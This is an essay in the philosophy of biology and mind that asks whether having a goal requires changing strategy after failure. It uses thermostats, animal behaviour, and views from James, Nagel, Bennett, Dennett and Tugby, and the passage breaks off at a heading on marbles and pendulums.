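# Whether Having a Goal Requires Changing Strategy After Failure

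## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to bring about or maintain a particular state of affairs. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists have argued since the nineteenth century about which things behave this way. Some cases seem clear. *Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau) classifies a woodpecker hunting for grubs as goal-directed and a pendulum returning to rest as not. It has proved much harder to say what separates the two, and *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) reports that the long search for necessary and sufficient conditions has produced no consensus.

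Under one proposal, which we can call the switching criterion, behaviour is goal-directed only if the system would try other means when its present means fail. A dog that finds the gate shut looks for a gap in the hedge, while a stone that lands on a ledge halfway down a hill stays there. The criterion fits both cases well enough. Cases in between, such as a heating control or an insect with a fixed routine, are harder because they seem to be after something yet never change their approach.

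A system's goal state is a neutral term for the state its behaviour tends to bring about or keep, such as a room at 20 °C. Even the stone has something like a goal state (the bottom of the hill), so identifying a goal state does not settle whether the system has a goal.

### The thermostat argument and the reply to it

A household thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a value that someone has chosen, the set point, and turns the heating on when the room is colder than that. Suppose the boiler breaks. The room cools, the thermostat goes on calling for heat, and it will never do anything else. It will not close a window or start an electric fire. From this some people conclude that it has no goals:

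1. Behaviour is goal-directed only if the system would try other means when its present means fail.
2. A thermostat never tries other means.
3. So a thermostat's behaviour is not goal-directed, and the thermostat has no goals.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Most of the dispute is about the first premise. The second looks like a plain fact about wiring, although people can disagree about what counts as a different means.

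Critics of the first premise usually reply that failing to adapt shows a lack of intelligence or knowledge, and does not settle whether the agent has a goal. We can call this the lack-of-ability reply. For example, a traveller might wait on a platform for a cancelled train because he does not know that a bus also goes to his town. Nobody would infer that he does not want to get home. The biologist E. S. Russell (2018) describes a similar case in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a chapter reprinted from a 1945 book. A pair of sparrows built a nest in his roof-gutter, and each time someone cleared it away they built another in the same bad place. Russell counts this as persistent goal-directed action, and adds that persistence can be "quite stereotyped and unintelligent".

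The reply is sound but has two gaps. First, the traveller and the sparrows fail to switch only in some situations. The traveller would take the bus if someone told him about it, and sparrows vary their behaviour in plenty of other situations. A thermostat can never switch, so a defender of the first premise can say that ignorance hides a goal only in something that is able to switch. Second, inability explains nothing unless there is already some reason to think a goal is present. A stone does not switch either, but we do not explain this by saying that it has a goal and is too stupid to switch. The critic therefore needs independent grounds for crediting the thermostat with a goal, and the usual candidate is feedback.

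### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

In negative feedback, the gap between the actual state and the goal state causes action that reduces the gap. In a thermostat, the gap is *e* = *r* − *y*, where *r* is the set point and *y* is the thermometer's reading. If *r* is 20 degrees and *y* is 17, the gap is 3 degrees and the heating comes on. As the room warms, *y* rises until *e* reaches zero and the heating goes off. The feedback is called "negative" because the action reduces the gap that triggered it.

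The set point is a value inside the thermostat, and the goal state is a condition of the room, so the thermostat can match its set point without the room reaching the goal state. If a cold draught blows on the sensor, the thermostat will hold its reading at 20 while the rest of the room gets too warm.

Lee and McShea trace the thesis that negative feedback must govern all goal-directed behaviour to Rosenblueth and his co-authors, writing in 1943. They also record Scheffler's 1959 objection that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. Since neither exists, no signal from the goal could have corrected the searchers' course. The objection does not apply to the thermostat, because the room it heats exists, but it does suggest that some goal-seekers do not need feedback from the goal.

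The philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed systems by two features, persistence and plasticity. In Bedau's account, a system is persistent with respect to a goal state if it can, within limits, adjust to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state. It is plastic if it can reach the state by different paths or from different starting points. Bedau illustrates both with the control of water in mammalian blood. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When drinking or sweating moves the water concentration away from about 90%, both rates change until it returns to that level.

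Neither plasticity nor persistence is the same as switching. Lee and McShea use the example of a homing torpedo, which is plastic because it finds its target whether the crew launch it from the south or the west. It steers by the sound of the ship in both cases. It is persistent because it returns to its course after a pod of whales has drawn it away, again by steering toward the sound. A system can therefore be persistent, and reach its goal from different starting points, while using only one means. Only the other part of plasticity, reaching the goal by different paths, is close to the switching criterion, but Nagel's definition does not require the system to take the second path because the first has failed.

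Nagel does not use "persistence" and "plasticity" in their everyday senses. In ordinary speech, a persistent person keeps trying, perhaps in exactly the same way each time. Russell uses "persistency" in roughly this sense, to mean that an animal goes on acting if it has not reached the goal. Nagel's persistence requires adjustment, and his plasticity does not involve learning.

### Four responses at a locked door

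A system might do different things when it fails. Suppose a woman comes home and her front door will not open. She might keep turning the handle in the same way, unaffected by the door staying shut. Repeating an act without responding to its failure is blind repetition. (Psychologists speak of perseveration when a person or animal continues with a response that has stopped working.) Or she might turn the handle harder and lean her weight on the door. This is compensation, which means increasing or decreasing the same action to offset a disturbance.

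She might instead walk round to the back door or ring the neighbour who keeps a spare key, as she has on other evenings. She has then switched from a means that failed to one she already knew, with the same goal. The equivalent in an animal or a machine is switching among built-in means. Finally, she might find a new means by noticing that the hinge pins are on the outside and knocking them out with a screwdriver, which she has never done or seen anyone do.

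The line between compensation and switching depends partly on how finely one describes the act. Leaning on the door is a switch if the earlier act is described as "turning the handle", but more of the same if it is described as "forcing the door". Russell separates cases where an animal uses another method after one has failed from cases where several methods normally work together and the rest make up for a weak one. His example of the second is a wound, which closes partly because the tissue underneath contracts and partly because skin cells spread over it. If either process is blocked, the other speeds up and the wound still heals in normal time. Someone watching only the wound might say that the body had switched methods, although the remaining process is just doing more of what it was already doing.

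Defenders of the first premise also have to say which of the last two responses they require, and both answers are awkward. If built-in alternatives are enough, an electrician could give a thermostat a goal by adding a relay that turns on an electric heater whenever the boiler has been broken for an hour, which is hard to believe. If the system must find a new means, the relay doesn't qualify, but neither do the stock responses of most animals, so a great deal of ordinary animal behaviour would not count as goal-directed. I suspect much of the premise's appeal comes from picturing the woman with the screwdriver while applying a standard that the relay would meet.

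### What kind of condition the first premise states

A falcon that catches a sparrow on its first dive has had no reason to switch strategy, but nobody would deny that it had a goal. The criterion therefore has to concern what a system would do after a failure, whether or not it ever fails. Bedau likewise describes the traditional view in terms of a *capacity* for plastic and persistent behaviour. A single failure to switch proves little, because the observer may have happened on the one obstacle for which the animal has no other strategy.

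The natural way to find out what a system would do is to interfere with it. Cziko's *Applying the Lessons of Bernard and Darwin to Behavioral Theory* describes a procedure for this. The experimenter guesses which variable the system is keeping steady, works out how far a disturbance should move that variable if nothing opposes it, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted, something is opposing the disturbance. The experimenter then finds and blocks the sense organ involved, and if the opposition stops, the guess was probably right. Cziko's example is a driver in a crosswind. The driver's turns of the wheel correlate with the gusts, but their purpose is to keep the car in its lane, so the same driver will turn the wheel the other way when the road begins to slope.

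This is a good test for control, and a thermostat with a working boiler would pass it, but it detects compensation. Testing the switching criterion requires disabling the means itself, by shutting off the boiler or locking the steering, and then seeing whether the system does anything else.

The premise is also ambiguous about what must be able to switch. It might mean that a particular act would give way to another with the same goal, or only that the system can switch somewhere in its repertoire. A rigid act by an otherwise flexible animal satisfies only the second reading. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that we can usually replace a statement about the goal of a behaviour with one about the goal of the organism. For example, reaching warmer places is both the goal of the swallow's migration and the swallow's goal in flying south. When a behaviour fails, however,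 this replacement can change what the premise requires. If the boiler dies and the owner lights a wood stove, the household has changed its strategy but the thermostat has not. Similarly, Russell describes rats that built much larger nests after experimenters removed their pituitary glands, which weakened their bodies' own control of temperature. No gland changed its strategy, but the rats kept warm by other means.

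The premise also states that switching is necessary for having a goal, but people often defend it with evidence that switching is sufficient. A thousand animals that switch and plainly have goals would not support the premise, because we would expect the same observations if switching were common among things with goals but not required. A machine that has no goal and shuffles through its settings at random would not refute it either. A refutation needs something that has a goal and would not switch. Lee and McShea suggest a different approach, treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree with more than one component. Switching might then make a system more goal-directed without marking the point where goal-directedness begins.

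The most important distinction is between a constitutive condition, which is part of what having a goal is, and an evidential condition, which only helps an observer tell that there is a goal. Okasha draws this distinction when discussing a disagreement between Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an internal program guides it. Nagel objected that we cannot observe the program, so we must be using something else to judge whether a process is goal-directed. Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how we recognise a thing is at best a fallible guide to what makes it that thing.

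The same applies to switching. If switching is only evidence of a goal, a thermostat's failure to switch leaves us with one less reason to think it has a goal, but other reasons may remain. On this reading, the argument works only if having a goal reliably produces switching, so that a system that doesn't switch has no goal. According to the lack-of-ability reply, however, a goal would produce switching only in a system that has another means and can detect that the current one has failed.

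### From Romeo to Nagel

The idea is older than the thermostat argument, and its first well-known statement was about minds. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, William James (1918) compares Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go around its edge. Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, soon climbs it. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same position explores until it gets down and out past the rim. James describes the frog's behavior as another case of "the fixed end, the varying means".

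James says that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them is "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality", and *Introduction to William James*, a later commentary, also takes it as the mark of the presence of mind. James does not offer it as a definition of intelligence, though he can be read that way because he says in the next sentence that we all use the test to tell an intelligent performance from a mechanical one. When he restates the principle a few pages later, he says that only actions done for an end and showing a choice of means are "indubitable expressions of Mind". Here he seems to be treating the choice of means as evidence of mind, since an action without it would leave us in doubt. He then adopts the criterion for the modest purpose of marking out the subject-matter of his book.

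James also reports an argument close to the modern one. If acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often wipe with the left. The physiologist Pflüger and the writer Lewes reasoned that if the acid set off the right leg as a trigger fires a gun, removing the foot would leave the stump waving and would not make the left leg move. They concluded that the leg must have moved for a purpose, and that the animal tried another means when the easiest failed. James declines to say whether they were right. In his next chapter he describes the wiping movements as so regular that they almost resemble a jumping-jack's, and he credits them to arrangements of cells and fibres in the spinal cord. He also notes there that if choosing suitable means is the test of mind, even blinking away a cinder seems to pass. The frog does switch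 means, but apparently among built-in ones, and James saw that this leaves room for a mechanical explanation.

In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, the psychologist William McDougall treats variation of means as a feature of living behaviour in general. In a chapter he added three and a half years after the first edition, he lists four marks of behaviour. The creature strives persistently towards an end, varies the kind and direction of its movements while an obstacle remains, acts as a whole organism, and usually does better when the situation recurs. The second mark is essentially the switching criterion. McDougall holds that all four marks appear at every level of behaviour, which suggests that they are necessary, but he calls them outward marks for an observer and adds that purposive behaviour also has an inner side. His third mark excludes the reflex movement of a single limb,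 so it would exclude the movement of the frog's leg.

Russell kept variation on his list of five characteristics but stated it less strictly. He wrote that action towards an unreached goal "may be varied" and that the list as a whole holds "normally, though not invariably". He did not claim more because of what he had seen in animals. A dung beetle that has lost its hind and middle legs keeps trying to roll its ball with the stumps and the tip of its abdomen, but one that has lost only its front legs is helpless, because nothing else on its body can replace their thrust. It would be odd to say that the second beetle no longer has a goal.

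Later philosophers counted more systems as goal-directed and required less of them. Lee and McShea report that Braithwaite, in 1953, made plasticity the distinguishing feature of goal-directedness, meaning movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Nagel added persistence, along with a further condition to exclude things like a marble in a bowl. Cziko, writing about control, adopts James's phrase about the fixed end and the varying means, but he counts even a change in the angle of a steering wheel as varying the means, which is a smaller change than Romeo made at the wall.

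The change affects whether a thermostat counts as goal-directed. McDougall would have excluded it both because it is a mechanism and because it never varies its means. Nagel, as Bedau quotes him, accepted that a steam engine is goal-directed with respect to its speed when a Watt governor holds that speed steady by feedback. The governor has no other means of controlling the speed if its linkage to the engine breaks, and Nagel did not require one.

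## The household thermostat

Suppose a thermostat has a set point of 20 °C and a one-degree band, so that it turns the heating on when its sensor falls to 19.5 °C and off when the sensor reaches 20.5 °C. It is 0 °C outside, and the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoors and outdoors. The room temperature *T* then changes at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = *H* − *k*(*T* − *A*)

where *A* is the outdoor temperature, *k* measures how leaky the room is, and *H* is the warming that comes from the boiler, say 4 degrees an hour when it runs and nothing when it doesn't. With the windows shut, let *k* be 0.05 per hour. A room at 20 degrees then loses 1 degree an hour. After the boiler goes off, the room takes about an hour to drift down through the band, and the boiler then needs about twenty minutes to bring it back up, so the heating runs for a quarter of the time.

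### A window, a boiler and a lamp

Someone opens a window, and the leakiness doubles. The room now cools through the band in half an hour and takes another half-hour to warm back up. The heating runs half the time instead of a quarter, and the average temperature stays near 20. Of the four responses at the locked door, this is compensation, because more of the same heating offsets the disturbance. The thermostat does this without detecting the window. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, describes the same feature in a car's cruise control, which senses speed but not hills, and still holds a steady speed uphill.

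The thermostat cannot fully compensate for a large disturbance. If someone opens the patio doors and *k* rises to 0.25, the boiler runs continuously and the room settles at 16 degrees, where it loses heat as fast as the boiler supplies it.

Now shut everything and let the boiler die. The room falls to about 12 degrees after ten hours and about 6 after a day, while the thermostat goes on calling for heat. Its output at 6 degrees is the same closed switch as at 19.5. This is blind repetition, with one qualification. The thermostat still responds to the room, since the call would end if a wood stove warmed the sensor to 20.5. But nothing in it registers whether the call is having any effect, and its switch is closed in just the same way whether the boiler is dead or the patio doors have overwhelmed it. (Some thermostats demand more heat as the gap widens. One of these would turn its demand up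 to the maximum, which is compensation, but the room would get no warmer.)

A lamp beside the sensor distorts its reading, as a cold draught would, but leaves the room too cold. If the lamp warms the sensor by 3 degrees, the sensor reads 20 when the room is at 17, and the thermostat holds the room between 16.5 and 17.5 for as long as the lamp is on. Cziko writes that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. While the sensor reads 20, the thermostat detects no failure and does not correct the cold room, so its behaviour is none of the four responses to failure.

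Extra heaters would not help here. Even with ten connected, the room would still settle at 17, because the thermostat cannot detect that the current heater has failed and so would not switch to another.

### The case for a goal

The best-known argument that machines like this have purposes is in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper was central to founding cybernetics, a new field studying complex systems.

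The three men classify behaviour by looking only at what goes into an object and what comes out. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, a definition they admit is vague but clarify with examples. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. People use guns for a purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how a gun works, and it fires just as well at random. They call a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful". They then tighten the definition, calling behaviour teleological (directed to an end) only if it is controlled by negative feedback, which responds to the gap between the object's current state and its goal, or the "error".

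*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) never mentions thermostats, but its definition fits them, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, uses one to illustrate the idea. The fit is slightly imperfect because the 1943 paper describes signals coming from the goal, as light comes from a moving lamp that a machine is chasing. A thermostat's signal comes from the room, not from its goal of 20 °C.

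Their definition does not require switching, and they allow for failure. One of their examples is a machine that chases a light but overcorrects, swinging further to each side until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth. His hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They describe both cases in terms of purpose, although neither the machine nor the patient's hand tries anything else. By the same reasoning, a thermostat signalling a broken boiler is behaving purposefully, since the error still keeps the switch closed.

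Rosenblueth and his colleagues openly restrict the meaning of "teleological" to behaviour controlled by error. They show that a machine can steer towards a final state without the future causing the present, which addressed a real worry at the time. But someone who thinks that having a goal requires changing strategy after failure can accept all of this and still say that error control isn't what she means by a goal.

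In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) call a household thermostat an agent. They define an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and say an agent promotes a goal by acting to achieve it, whether or not the agent succeeds or even could succeed. In their view, a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it spontaneously aborts. If that is right, a thermostat still has its goal when the boiler is broken.

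They also separate having a goal from being able to vary one's means, much as the lack-of-ability reply does. Their list of characteristics associated with intelligence includes diversity (having several ways of reaching a goal), ingenuity (using different methods in different circumstances) and novelty (using a way that the agent has no experience of, as when a bird trapped in an airport builds its nest on a steel beam). A thermostat has none of these, but they credit it with persistence and plasticity. They treat those two qualities as the minimum for any intelligence, so they consider a thermostat intelligent to some small degree. They don't consider a piece of granite intelligent at all, because it has neither quality.

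This is a little awkward, because they say they follow James in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, and a thermostat with one boiler has only one means. They avoid contradiction only by adding that lower forms of intelligence need just persistence and plasticity, and by defining both generously. Plasticity for them includes reaching the goal from different starting points and being open to having the goal changed. A thermostat does the first whenever the room starts cold and the second whenever someone turns the dial. They define persistence as continuing to work towards a goal for an extended period despite difficulties, which is much closer to Russell's everyday persistency than to Nagel's adjustment. A thermostat that has called for heat from a dead boiler for a day has persisted in this sense, although this counts as blind repetition on the scale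 used above.

Levin and Resnik therefore support the lack-of-ability reply only in a modest form. Their thermostat has a simple goal and a very small amount of intelligence, but lacks the further abilities that would let it change its approach. They don't describe anything that has a goal and no intelligence at all. They say that goal-directedness has associated characteristics but no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and that a goal exists wherever the tools of fields like control theory give good prediction and control. The thermostat easily meets this standard, since control theory describes it very well, but it's less clear that a defender of the switching criterion has to accept the standard.

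### Bennett's argument from a single mechanism

A thermostat might meet all of these definitions and still give us no reason to talk about goals. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues roughly this in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. We can say that his thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 °F, or we can say that its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever its temperature rises to 70. The switch rule covers all the behaviour that the goal was meant to explain, and an engineer can explain the rule without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett concludes that the goal description is false, though he grants that it is stimulating and has some philosophical interest.

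Bennett prefers the mechanical description because physical and chemical explanations are broader and deeper than explanations by wants and thoughts, and can be more precise. Explanations by wants and thoughts therefore need some justification, which they have when they group together episodes that no single mechanical description would group. Bennett calls this requirement the unity condition. For example, an animal looking for food may run, dig, leap or keep still, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. These movements have little in common physically except that each is likely to get it food. Someone who knows that the animal wants food can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, which nobody could do with a rule linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement. Bennett treats the unity condition as a matter of degree, with the thermostat at the bottom, creatures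 that use thousands of different mechanisms at the top, and a range in between where talk of wants is "permissible but not very good".

The three troubles support his view of the thermostat. The rule that the switch closes when its own temperature falls to 19.5 and opens at 20.5 gives the right prediction with the window open, the boiler dead or the lamp on. The goal description fails with the lamp on, because something doing what it could to keep the room at 20 would keep the heating on while the room was at 17. We could repair the description by saying that the goal is to keep the sensor at 20, but it would then only restate the rule about the switch.

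A defender of the thermostat might reply that the goal, unlike the rule about the switch, tells us that the room will be at about 20 tomorrow whatever anyone does with the windows. That is useful to someone who doesn't know how a thermostat works. But if we add to the rule that the boiler warms the room by 4 degrees an hour, we get the same prediction and also learn that it will fail if someone opens the patio doors. A more promising reply is that "keeps the room near 20" covers all thermostats, even though they share no single mechanism. Some use a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and others use an electronic sensor and a chip. But Bennett's condition is about the various episodes in the life of one system, and each thermostat has only one mechanism.

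Some critics say that cells only follow the rules of chemistry. Levin and Resnik reply that every system with goals, including a human being, has some underlying physical mechanism. This does not answer Bennett's objection, because he accepts that each thing an animal does has a chemical explanation and objects only when one simple mechanism accounts for the whole pattern. Levin and Resnik also concede that some low-level goal-directedness, such as homeostasis (the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady), might be best explained without mentioning agency or intelligence. A thermostat seems at least as simple as homeostasis.

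The weakest step in Bennett's argument is the move from calling a goal description unnecessary to calling it false. The description could be redundant and still be true, just as it would be true to add that the switch had closed after fully describing how its parts moved. Bennett would need to show that attributing a goal to a system claims more than that it behaves in a certain pattern. He appeals to our reaction to a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. It looks as if the chameleon wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. If we then found that one fairly simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, Bennett expects thoughtful people to feel that there had never been anything more to the behavior than this mechanism. Many people probably would, but others might think they had just found out how the chameleon pursues its goal.

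Bennett thinks a creature with only one means could have a goal, provided it had many ways of telling when to use it, so he does not defend the switching criterion. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had objected that the unity condition would deny intentions to a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that this depends on what triggers the movement. He sees no strong reason to call the movement goal-seeking if it always follows one kind of stimulus, but if it follows a wide variety of sensory clues, it looks like goal-seeking and also satisfies his condition. His complaint about the thermostat is that its one sensor and one switch follow one rule, and this complaint would hold even if the boiler never broke.

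### Dennett's enriched thermostat

Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, is more willing to attribute beliefs and desires to thermostats. In what he calls the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He claims that a true believer is just a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way. This standard excludes some things, such as a lectern. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but we already knew it would stay and made up the desire to fit.

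Dennett treats the thermostat as a borderline case. For the sake of argument, we might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. But this already gives it too much, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say only that it can take some thing A to be too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if we attached it to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if we attached it to one.

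Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to a tank or a train without rebuilding it. Eventually its internal states could fit practically only one job, though Dennett says this is never so in principle. At that point he is willing to say the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

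The same reasoning applies to goals. If the simple thermostat has a goal, the plumbing, not anything inside it, makes that goal a warm room rather than a full tank. The enriched thermostat's own parts do much more to determine its goal. It would also cope with the lamp, because its sensor would read 20 while its eye saw people shivering, and it could treat the mismatch as a sign that something was wrong. With the dead boiler, it might notice that the oil had run out and order more. Dennett is not setting a test of adaptation here, and he treats the added ways of sensing as no less important than the added ways of heating. But his example suggests a role for alternative means that the switching criterion misses. They may help determine which goal a system has, even if it could have some goal without them.

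Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett should adopt the unity condition outright, which he says would save Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". Dennett's own view is close to Bennett's. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone, and argues that they would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. The Martians would miss very little about a simple thermostat, because it always acts by closing the same switch. The remaining difference is that Bennett says such a thing has no wants at all, while Dennett treats it as a degenerate case of something that has them.

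### A thermostat with a second heater

Nobody sells Dennett's device, but thermostats that control two heaters are common. Natural Resources Canada explains why heat pumps need them. A heat pump that draws heat from the outdoor air absorbs less as the air gets colder. At a certain outdoor temperature, the thermal balance point, it supplies exactly as much heat as the house loses. Below that, the house needs supplementary heat, usually from electric elements or a furnace. Most heat pumps also have a minimum operating temperature, between −15 °C and −25 °C for newer models, below which they cannot run.

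The Building Science Education Solution Center's *Smart Thermostats and Dual Fuel Control* (2024), a set of teaching notes from the US Department of Energy, describes two ways of turning on the backup heater. In the droop method, the backup has a set point 3 °F (about 1.7 °C) below the heat pump's. When the heat pump can't hold the indoor temperature, the room cools to the lower set point, the backup comes on, and both heaters run together. In the balance-point method, an installer calculates the outdoor temperature at which the heat pump will no longer provide enough heat and programs the controls to switch to the backup at that temperature, so only one heater runs at a time.

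Neither method quite drops a means because it has failed, although at first sight both seem to switch, like the electrician's relay from the previous section. With the droop method, the backup responds to a shortfall in the room's temperature, but the heat pump keeps running, so it is more like Russell's wound, where one process makes up for another. The balance-point method does drop the heat pump, but in response to the weather rather than a failure. If the heat pump broke down on a mild day, a control that followed only this rule would leave the backup off while the house went cold.

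The droop method would do better on the mild day, since the room would eventually cool to the lower set point, but it still responds only to the size of the gap. The Department of Energy warns owners of heat pumps against conventional programmable thermostats for this reason. If the owner turns the set point up sharply in the morning, the backup comes on at once even though the heat pump is working, because the control does not distinguish a failing heater from a raised set point. Google's Nest thermostats have a setting that comes closer to responding to failure, since it allows auxiliary heat after the system has tried for a set time without reaching the target.

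If we generously count all of this as switching among built-in means, then under the switching criterion the two-stage thermostat meets a condition for having a goal that the one-stage thermostat did not. It is hard to see what goal it has gained. It has the same main set point and sensor, and differs only in being able to hold a comfortable temperature on colder nights. If the backup's fuse blew unnoticed, we would have to say that the thermostat's behaviour was no longer goal-directed, although it would behave exactly as before on all but the coldest nights. It seems more natural to say that the thermostat had lost an ability.

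Suppose a house has two thermostats. One controls a heat pump and is set to 20 °C, and the other controls electric baseboards and is set to 18 °C. Natural Resources Canada recommends this kind of arrangement, with the supplementary set point 2 to 3 °C below the heat pump's. Each thermostat has only one means of heating the house, but together they do everything that the droop method does. If neither thermostat has a goal, it would be strange if putting them both in one case created one.

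Bennett and Dennett would probably agree that the second heater changes little. The rule "the switch closes at 19.5" becomes "one switch closes at 19.5 and the other at 18", which is still short and mechanical. That may put the device slightly above the bottom of Bennett's scale, but still far from the animal that goes after a rabbit somehow. In Dennett's terms, the second heater barely narrows down what the device is about, because the same controls could run a water tank with a main pump and a standby pump. Levin and Resnik would say that the thermostat has gained diversity and is a little more intelligent, but has the same goal as before.

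The stricter version of the switching criterion requires a system to find its new means, so the two-stage thermostat is not a counterexample to it. Ashby's homeostat, a machine that rewires itself when it fails, comes closer to meeting this requirement than any heating control. Someone already sure that thermostats have no goals can also agree that adding a second heater doesn't give them a goal.

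### Can something block a goal without removing it?

If a thermostat never brings the room to 20 degrees, as when the boiler is dead, why say that 20 degrees is its goal? Tugby calls this the problem of failure, and it arises for anyone who, like Nagel, explains goals by patterns of behaviour. The usual solution is to appeal to what the system would do in other circumstances. We can say that a cat crouching in front of a mousehole has the goal of catching a mouse, even if none appears, because it would chase one if it saw one.

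Tugby's main point is that this solution faces a known problem from the philosophy of dispositions, which are properties like fragility or solubility. An electric wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. But suppose a machine would cut the power at the moment of contact. The wire is live until then, yet current would not flow. Philosophers call such a machine a fink. For the cat, Tugby imagines an owner who would bring out salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, even though catching a mouse was its goal until that moment.

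Another kind of interference, which philosophers call an antidote, blocks the result without changing the thing itself. Boron rods in a pile of uranium absorb radiation and prevent a chain reaction that the uranium is still disposed to produce. A mimicker produces the result without the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man who hates the sound it makes when struck would tear it apart if he heard someone strike it.

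The thermostat's problems fit these categories. A broken boiler is like the boron rods, because the thermostat is intact and something outside it prevents the room from warming. This assumes that the boiler isn't part of the system. If it is, the breakdown has damaged the thing that is supposed to have the goal. The lamp resembles a case that Tugby takes from earlier critics of Nagel, in which a bird of prey means to kill but regularly only wounds. Tugby suggests that odd shadows might be disorienting the bird. An observer who saw only its behaviour might conclude that wounding was its goal, just as someone who saw only the room might conclude that the thermostat was set to 17.

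Tugby suggests that goals may be real powers of complex systems. A power is directed at a result whether or not the result ever occurs, so something could block a goal for years without removing it. If that is right, we can't infer from the cold room that the thermostat has no goal. Defenders of the switching criterion should welcome this point too, because their criterion is about what a system would do. An animal that fell asleep every time its first attempt failed might still have the ability to try something else.

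But none of this shows that the thermostat has a goal. The dead boiler blocks its power to warm the room, but the thermostat never had a power to try other means. Tugby's argument applies to systems that fail to reach their goal state, while the switching criterion concerns systems that have no second approach. We would have to decide independently that a power to keep a room warm in one way is enough for a goal. Tugby leaves this open, because he characterises goal-directed powers as plastic and persistent without saying how plastic or persistent they must be. He notes that with a low threshold almost every power might count. He also admits that it is unclear whether powers can account for goals that are impossible to achieve, whereas Levin and Resnik readily accept such goals.

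### Whose goal is it?

Many people who deny that thermostats have goals would say the same of a better thermostat. They may think that a warm room is the householder's goal and the thermostat merely serves it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* calls the thermostat the classic simple example of a goal-directed system, but adds that it isn't autonomous, because its designers built its goals into it. By contrast, an organism's basic goal is its own survival, and its other goals, such as keeping warm, contribute to that.

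Cziko makes a related contrast between a cruise control, which has buttons that set its speed, and a human driver, who has none. A passenger can ask the driver to slow down, but the driver may ignore the request or speed up to annoy the passenger. The set point usually comes from outside in engineered systems, whereas in living ones it comes from somewhere within. Oddly, Levin and Resnik use much the same fact in the thermostat's favour, since they count being open to a change of goal as part of plasticity.

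When Rosenblueth and his colleagues call a torpedo intrinsically purposeful, they mean that steering towards a target is part of how it works, which is not true of a gun. They do not mean that the torpedo chose the target, so a thermostat's goal can also be intrinsic in their sense even though somebody else assigned it.

A goal assigned by someone else is probably still a goal. A soldier whose commander orders her to hold a bridge has the goal of holding it. Organisms did not choose their most basic goals either, and Principia Cybernetica Web itself says that natural selection built survival into them. A designer's intention also does not reliably determine what a device does. If an installer wires a thermostat backwards, so that the heating comes on when the room is too warm, the designer's wish for 20 degrees does not make 20 degrees the goal state. Tugby reports that Nagel and others with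 similar views regard the designer's intentions as neither necessary nor sufficient, since a suitable system might come together by accident. Bennett similarly thinks that what an animal wants depends on how it does and would behave in various environments, not on how it came to be that way.

The soldier also differs from the thermostat because she cares about other things, and she could weigh them against the order and refuse. If the householder turns the dial down to 5, the room goes cold without any resistance from the thermostat, which has no other goals that the change could harm.

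The most common reason for denying that a thermostat has a goal may be that nothing is at stake for it. A person whose body temperature goes far outside the range of about 35 to 40 °C will die. A thermostat in a room at 6 °C still works as well as ever, though the pipes may freeze and the family may be miserable.

That difference is real, but it isn't obvious that having a goal requires a stake of this kind. A woman doing a crossword on a train has a goal, though she won't be worse off in any important way if she fails to finish. We could count her mild annoyance as a stake, but then we are requiring feelings rather than a threat to survival. A threat to survival also doesn't seem sufficient on its own. If a thermostat's circuits stopped working below 10 °C, its continued operation would depend on keeping the room warm, but it's hard to believe that this would give it a goal.

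These reasons, good or bad, do not depend on adaptation. Dennett's enriched thermostat could detect the lamp, find a new oil dealer and deal with a draught, but someone else would still have chosen the temperature it maintains, and the cold would still do it no harm. Anyone who denies goals to the ordinary thermostat for these reasons must also deny them to the enriched one, however many other means it would try.

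## The marble in a bowl and the pendulum

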